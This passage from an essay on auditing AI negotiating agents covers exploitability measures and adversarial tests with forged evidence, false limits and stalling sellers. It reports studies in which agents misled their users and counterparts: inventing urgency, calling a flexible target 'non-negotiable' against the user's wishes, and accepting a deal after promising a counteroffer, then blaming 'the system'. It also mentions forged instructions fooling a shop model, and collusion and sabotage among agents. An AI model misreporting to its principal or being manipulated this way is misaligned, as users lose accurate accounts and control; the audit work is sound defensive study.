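The trainer can calculate all this because it has the practice sellers' limits. In real negotiations, an agent would have to estimate them, so training should include sellers who lie about their limits and sellers who can prove them. Practice opponents should also come from several model families. One of Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller models seemed to improve, but its gain came mostly against a buyer from the same model family as the ones it had practised on.

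Leaving the final decision to ordinary code may be easier. The trained model would haggle, and a separate program would make the random draw whenever the seller's last price was above $70. The program can follow the 71% limit exactly, and pleas or insults can't affect the draw.

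## Audits and mandates: checking that a concession policy cannot be exploited

If ordinary code makes the final draw, an auditor can check the odds by reading the code. But a language model haggles with the seller beforehand, and the code relies on an estimate of the seller's limit. To check the haggling and the estimate, the auditor has to bargain against the agent and see how much a determined seller can get.

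### Measuring what a counterpart can gain

A policy's *exploitability* is the most a counterpart can gain by departing from honest play:

exploitability = counterpart's average gain from its best strategy − its average gain from honest play

A bicycle seller who would accept as little as $40 but asks for $70, which he thinks is fair, gains $30. If the buyer's agent accepts any price up to $100, the seller could ask for $100 and gain $60, so the agent's exploitability is the extra $30. If the agent never pays more than $70, its exploitability is zero. The measure depends on what the auditor considers fair. An auditor who considered $82 fair would start from a gain of $42 and find no exploitability in an agent that always paid $82.

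When the policy is a short formula, the auditor can calculate the seller's best strategy by working backwards from the last round. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in TERMS-Bench with the roles reversed. Their simulated counterpart follows a known formula, so they can calculate a near-optimal policy for the agent and measure how much less each language model wins. To measure how much a clever seller could take from the agent, an auditor would instead fix the agent's policy and look for the seller's best reply.

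Nobody can do this calculation in full for a language model, because the seller can write anything. The auditor can try a list of tactics, or train a seller, rewarded for its own gain, against a frozen copy of the agent. Both methods give only a lower bound, since the search may have missed a better strategy. For example, the multi-buyer seller that Liu and colleagues trained learned to ask high prices only after about 30 of its 72 training steps. An auditor who stopped at step 25 would have seen a seller that made almost no profit, and might have concluded that the buyers were hard to exploit.

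A search for exploits can prove that an agent is exploitable, but not that it is safe. An audit report should therefore state how thoroughly the auditor searched, including how many negotiations the seller practised on and whether it could remember earlier ones.

Random variation can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose the auditor tries 50 tactics at prices around $82, with 100 runs each, and every tactic really earns the seller $29.40 on average. The best of the 50 would still appear to earn almost $34. The auditor should repeat the best-scoring tactic in new runs before reporting its gain.

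The six types of counterpart in TERMS-Bench are a reasonable starting point. Four of them differ in whether their prices respond mainly to the agent's recent behaviour or to their own hidden situation, and in whether their messages reveal their stance. The fifth sets its prices noisily, and the sixth bargains hard and sends messages that pressure the agent. But none of them looks for weaknesses in the particular agent it faces.

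### An audit of the bicycle buyer's agent

Suppose, as an illustration with invented results, that an auditor tests two versions of the buyer's agent. Both should follow Yudkowsky's rule and accept a price *p* above $70 with a probability below 30 / (*p* − 40), so that a seller with a limit of $40 never gains more than $30 on average. In version A, code makes the random draw. In version B, the language model has the rule in its instructions and decides whether to accept. A simulated seller asks for a price it calls fair, and the auditor raises that price from $70 to $90.

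| Claimed fair price | Highest safe acceptance rate | A accepts | Seller's average gain from A | B accepts | Seller's average gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 100% | 100% | $30.00 | 100% | $30.00 |
| $74 | 88.2% | 86.5% | $29.40 | 97% | $32.98 |
| $78 | 78.9% | 77.4% | $29.40 | 85% | $32.30 |
| $82 | 71.4% | 70.0% | $29.40 | 66% | $27.72 |
| $86 | 65.2% | 63.9% | $29.40 | 40% | $18.40 |
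| $90 | 60.0% | 58.8% | $29.40 | 15% | $7.50 |

Version A passes and version B fails. Sellers do best against B by asking for $74, because B is strict about outrageous prices but lax about slightly high ones, which probably feels natural. An auditor who tested only $90 would have passed B.

The test needs many runs. With 100 runs at $82, the seller's measured average would typically be off by about $1.90, which is far too much to tell $29.40 from $30. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is about 19 cents. The operator could reduce the number of runs needed by having the agent accept $82 only 65% of the time. The seller would then average $27.30, and 500 runs would give about as much confidence as 10,000 did before. But this would cost the buyer, on average, another 90 cents for every $82 offer.

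**False limits.** In the next test, the seller lies about its reservation value. If the agent believes any limit the seller states and offers an equal split, each dollar the seller adds to its limit earns it 50 cents. Claiming $64 raises the seller's gain from $30 to $42, and claiming $98 raises it to $59. The auditor should also give the seller forged evidence, such as an edited screenshot of another buyer's offer.

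Sellers whose limit really is above $40 need a separate test, because an agent that assumes every limit is $40 encourages them to demand more. A seller with a limit of $60 averages $14.70 by honestly asking for the equal split of $80, and $19.60 by asking for $100. An auditor can detect the problem by comparing these two averages. Checking only whether sellers got more than their fair share would miss it, because $19.60 is still less than the $20 an equal split would give.

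**Stalling and coming back.** So far the seller has made a single offer. Suppose instead that it can return with a lower price after a refusal, and that the agent makes one random draw per bicycle and compares each new price with that draw. The seller can start at $100 and lower the price gradually until the agent accepts. It then averages about $50 per bicycle, although any one of those prices would have averaged at most $29.40 as the only offer. To prevent this, the agent can haggle freely but should make the draw only after the seller names a final price, and a refusal must then end the negotiation.

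The auditor also has to count the seller's gain per bicycle rather than per conversation. If the auditor resets the agent between conversations and scores each one separately, a seller who keeps coming back under new names will look harmless.

To test appeals, the auditor keeps the price at $82 and changes only the seller's message. The seller might state the price plainly, plead hardship, insult the agent, or complain that another buyer's agent paid more. The agent fails if any version raises the acceptance rate above 71.4%. A message is exempt if it contains a fact that the agent can check and that should change its estimate of the seller's limit, such as a genuine written offer from someone else. The auditor should test genuine and forged offers separately.

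An agent that refused every offer would pass all of these tests, so the auditor also needs sincere sellers, who will not accept less than $82, and must count how many deals the agent loses with them. In a simulation, the sincere seller and the pretender can send identical messages and differ only when the agent holds firm, at which point the pretender takes $70 and the sincere seller leaves.

| Policy | Exploitability | Deals lost with sincere $82 sellers | Buyer's average gain from those sellers |
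|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| Never pay more than $70 | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| Accept $82 with probability 0.70 | $0 | 30% | $12.60 |
| Pay anything up to $100 | $30 | 0% | $18.00 |

The third row assumes that the seller's limit really is $40 and that refusals are final, so the other tests have to come first.

Even a thorough audit of one agent can miss problems that appear only when many agents interact. The freight carrier, for example, bargained well one-on-one and then lost its jobs to rivals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to bad results for the whole system, and reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. Splitting the difference could be such a quirk. It costs little in one sale, but if most agents do it, every seller has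 a reason to open with a higher price.

### Tests that leave out the user

Most tests of negotiating agents give the agent a written description of its user's wishes and no further contact with the user. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, examined what changes when the user stays in the conversation. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In half of the negotiations, neither side had a user present. In the other half, one side's agent had to learn its user's preferences by asking, could consult the user privately during the talks, and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

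Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple buying and selling game and 12.4% in the bicycle sale, but only 1.4% in a car sale. Earnings did not change significantly in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods. The agents opened more aggressively in some games, and they made smaller concessions in six of the seven. They also made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9.

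They also behaved worse. Pan and colleagues had a language model look for false or misleading statements, made-up urgency, and terms outside the scope of the deal. The researchers also tested a passive user, who answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", and a user who took part only in the opening consultation.

| User | Change in earnings | Runs with misbehaviour toward the user | Runs with misbehaviour toward the counterpart |
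|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | | | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The extra earnings depended on what the user said, but much of the misbehaviour appeared even when the user said nothing useful. The correlation between an agent's misbehaviour and its earnings was close to zero. In one case, an agent told its passive user that it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal and then blamed "the system".

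Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved toward its user in 50% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%, so the averages across models are a poor guide to how any particular product behaves.

It isn't clear why a user's presence has this effect. An agent with a user has more conversations, and so more chances to say something false. Pan and colleagues attribute about a third of the increase in misbehaviour toward counterparts to longer talks. Misbehaviour toward the user has no baseline for comparison, because an agent without a user has no user to mislead. Real people may also affect agents differently from simulated ones.

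Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs with a user present, compared with 2.9% without one. One user told the agent that a figure was only a target and asked it not to make the figure sound firmer than that, but the agent still told the counterpart that it was "non-negotiable".

If the bicycle buyer's agent did this with $70, a sincere seller might leave without ever suggesting $77.50. If the seller's agent did it, the buyer's agent would face a false reservation value that the seller never asked anyone to claim. An audit without users would rarely reveal the problem, so the auditor should run the same tests with an absent, a passive and an active user, and read what the agent tells both its user and the counterpart.

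Final approval by the user is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. In a buying and selling game, an agent urged its user to accept a deal, saying the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. A developer could have software copy the offers from the negotiation record onto the approval screen, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

A few other published tests examine loyalty. Pan and colleagues took the bicycle game from PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi built in 2026 to test whether agents stay loyal to the people they represent. Agents can fail to do so. Another 2026 test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, puts personal agents under pressure over privacy, consent and evidence, but the user is again only a written description. These tests can help find disloyal behaviour, but they don't replace a search for the most a counterpart could gain.

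### What the principal authorises

An auditor can check whether an agent follows its policy, but the principal must first authorise that policy. Anthropic has been considering how this might work, according to the Financial Times report of October 2026 on its talks with law firms. One idea is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the company is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, and how often an agent should consult its user.

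For the bicycle, such a mandate might cover:

- the $100 limit, and the $70 that the agent should treat as fair;
- whether the agent may turn down $82 at random, even though the buyer would gain from the purchase;
- what the agent may tell the seller about the buyer;
- what proof it needs before it believes a seller's limit;
- when it must ask the buyer, and how the buyer can change these instructions.

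The last item is important because people forge instructions, as the journalists did with the board notes at the Wall Street Journal's office shop. A signed mandate would help only if software checked the signature. If the language model judges whether a document looks genuine, a good forgery will work as well as a real mandate. (The shop's model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers its customers, according to the Journal's account in To Vima, a Greek newspaper.)

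Consulting the buyer at the start is worthwhile. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, an opening consultation alone produced about half of the extra earnings. The start is also the best time to find out that the buyer would rather go without a bicycle than pay more than $85.

Consulting the buyer after a refusal is riskier, because the rule would stop deterring sellers if buyers overruled even a few refusals. If the agent refuses $82 in 30% of cases, sellers profit from asking for $82 once buyers overrule more than one in 21 of those refusals. An operator who wants to keep the rule has to let buyers accept or reject it before the talks begin.

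### How loyal an agent should be

Lawyers are a natural model for an agent that is loyal to its client but also cares about a reasonable outcome, though copying their rules exactly could make agents less honest. The American Bar Association's model rules leave the decision to settle with the client and forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact. But under an official comment, statements about what settlement a client would accept don't usually count as material facts. By that standard, an agent could tell the seller that the buyer's maximum is $70 when it is really $100.

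Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the model should behave, is stricter. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and it shouldn't tell even white lies. A buyer's agent that followed the constitution could keep its $100 limit secret but couldn't claim the limit was $70. It could still refuse $82, because Yudkowsky's rule doesn't require lying. The constitution doesn't specify how much the agent should concede to a seller who sincerely thinks $82 is fair.

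Honesty at this level would also make agents' claims more useful. If a buyer's agent knew that a seller's agent never misstated its limit, it could work out the correct equal split without demanding proof. But the seller could still lie to its own agent, which would pass on the lie in good faith. The buyer's agent would also need a reliable way to tell which model it was dealing with, since any program can claim to be an honest one.

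An agent that considers others may do nearly as well for its principal as a ruthless one. In Project Swap, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everybody would get one. That was fine in an experiment among colleagues, but in a real market, a principal should know beforehand if an agent may give up some of the principal's gain to benefit a stranger.

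### Brokers, licences and tests of understanding

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI agents that trade on people's behalf didn't yet exist. Its Project Swap report draws on the rules for human agents. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need a similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

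A duty to seek the best price is harder to apply to a bicycle than to a share. A share has many buyers and sellers and a public price, so a regulator can see whether a broker missed a better one. The bicycle has one seller, and the best available price depends on how the agent bargains. The duty could also conflict with a policy of refusing unfair prices. When an agent randomly turns down a price of $82, this buyer misses the best available deal, even though the policy gets buyers as a group better prices. A certifier would have to judge the policy over many negotiations and check that each buyer had agreed to it.

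The test of understanding is a good idea, but it needs more questions than Project Swap asked. Anthropic found 61% agreement between agents' and employees' book rankings, which is far better than guessing when averaged over 201 employees. But an agent that ranked the ten books at random would do about as well or better for any one employee a quarter of the time, so a certifier couldn't use such a score to show that a particular agent understood a particular person.

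The questions for a buyer's agent should be about the choices it will have to make. After the interview, the agent could predict, for example, whether the buyer would prefer a bicycle at $85 or no bicycle, and a blue one today or a better one next week. The buyer then answers the same questions. A wrong prediction on the first question would show that the agent has the wrong price limit.

A certificate also applies only to the version the auditor tested. A new model can change an agent's acceptance rates even if its instructions stay the same, so the operator should repeat the audit after every update.

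### Publishing the policy

Refusals deter only the sellers who expect them, which is a strong reason for an operator to publish the policy.

Publishing the concession policy can reveal the buyer's limit. If the agent announces that it considers an equal split fair and that the fair price is $70, a seller whose limit is $40 can work out that the buyer's is $100, because $70 is halfway between them. The acceptance rule still makes asking for the full $100 unprofitable, but it doesn't stop the seller from claiming a limit just below $100. An operator who publishes the policy should therefore also require proof of sellers' limits.

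Using the going rate as the fair price would avoid the leak, because the going rate depends on other people's sales, not this buyer's limit. In the example, though, the buyer would pay $82. A less expensive solution is to publish the general rule and keep each buyer's figures private. The operator could announce that its agents accept prices above their own fair price only some of the time, with odds that leave the seller slightly worse off than the fair price would. Sellers would learn that inflated demands earn them less on average, but not what this buyer considers fair. The agent would still have to avoid revealing that figure during the talks, as it would if it stopped at exactly $70 every time.

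An independent auditor could make such an announcement believable. The auditor would see the private figures, run the tests, and publish the largest gain by any simulated seller, as a share of the surplus. If operators publish hashes of their random numbers in advance, the auditor can later check real refusals too.

How much more an operator should publish depends on what makes the decisions. A seller who reads the code for a random draw learns the odds but can't change them. A language model's full instructions are more useful to an attacker, who can test messages on a private copy until one works.
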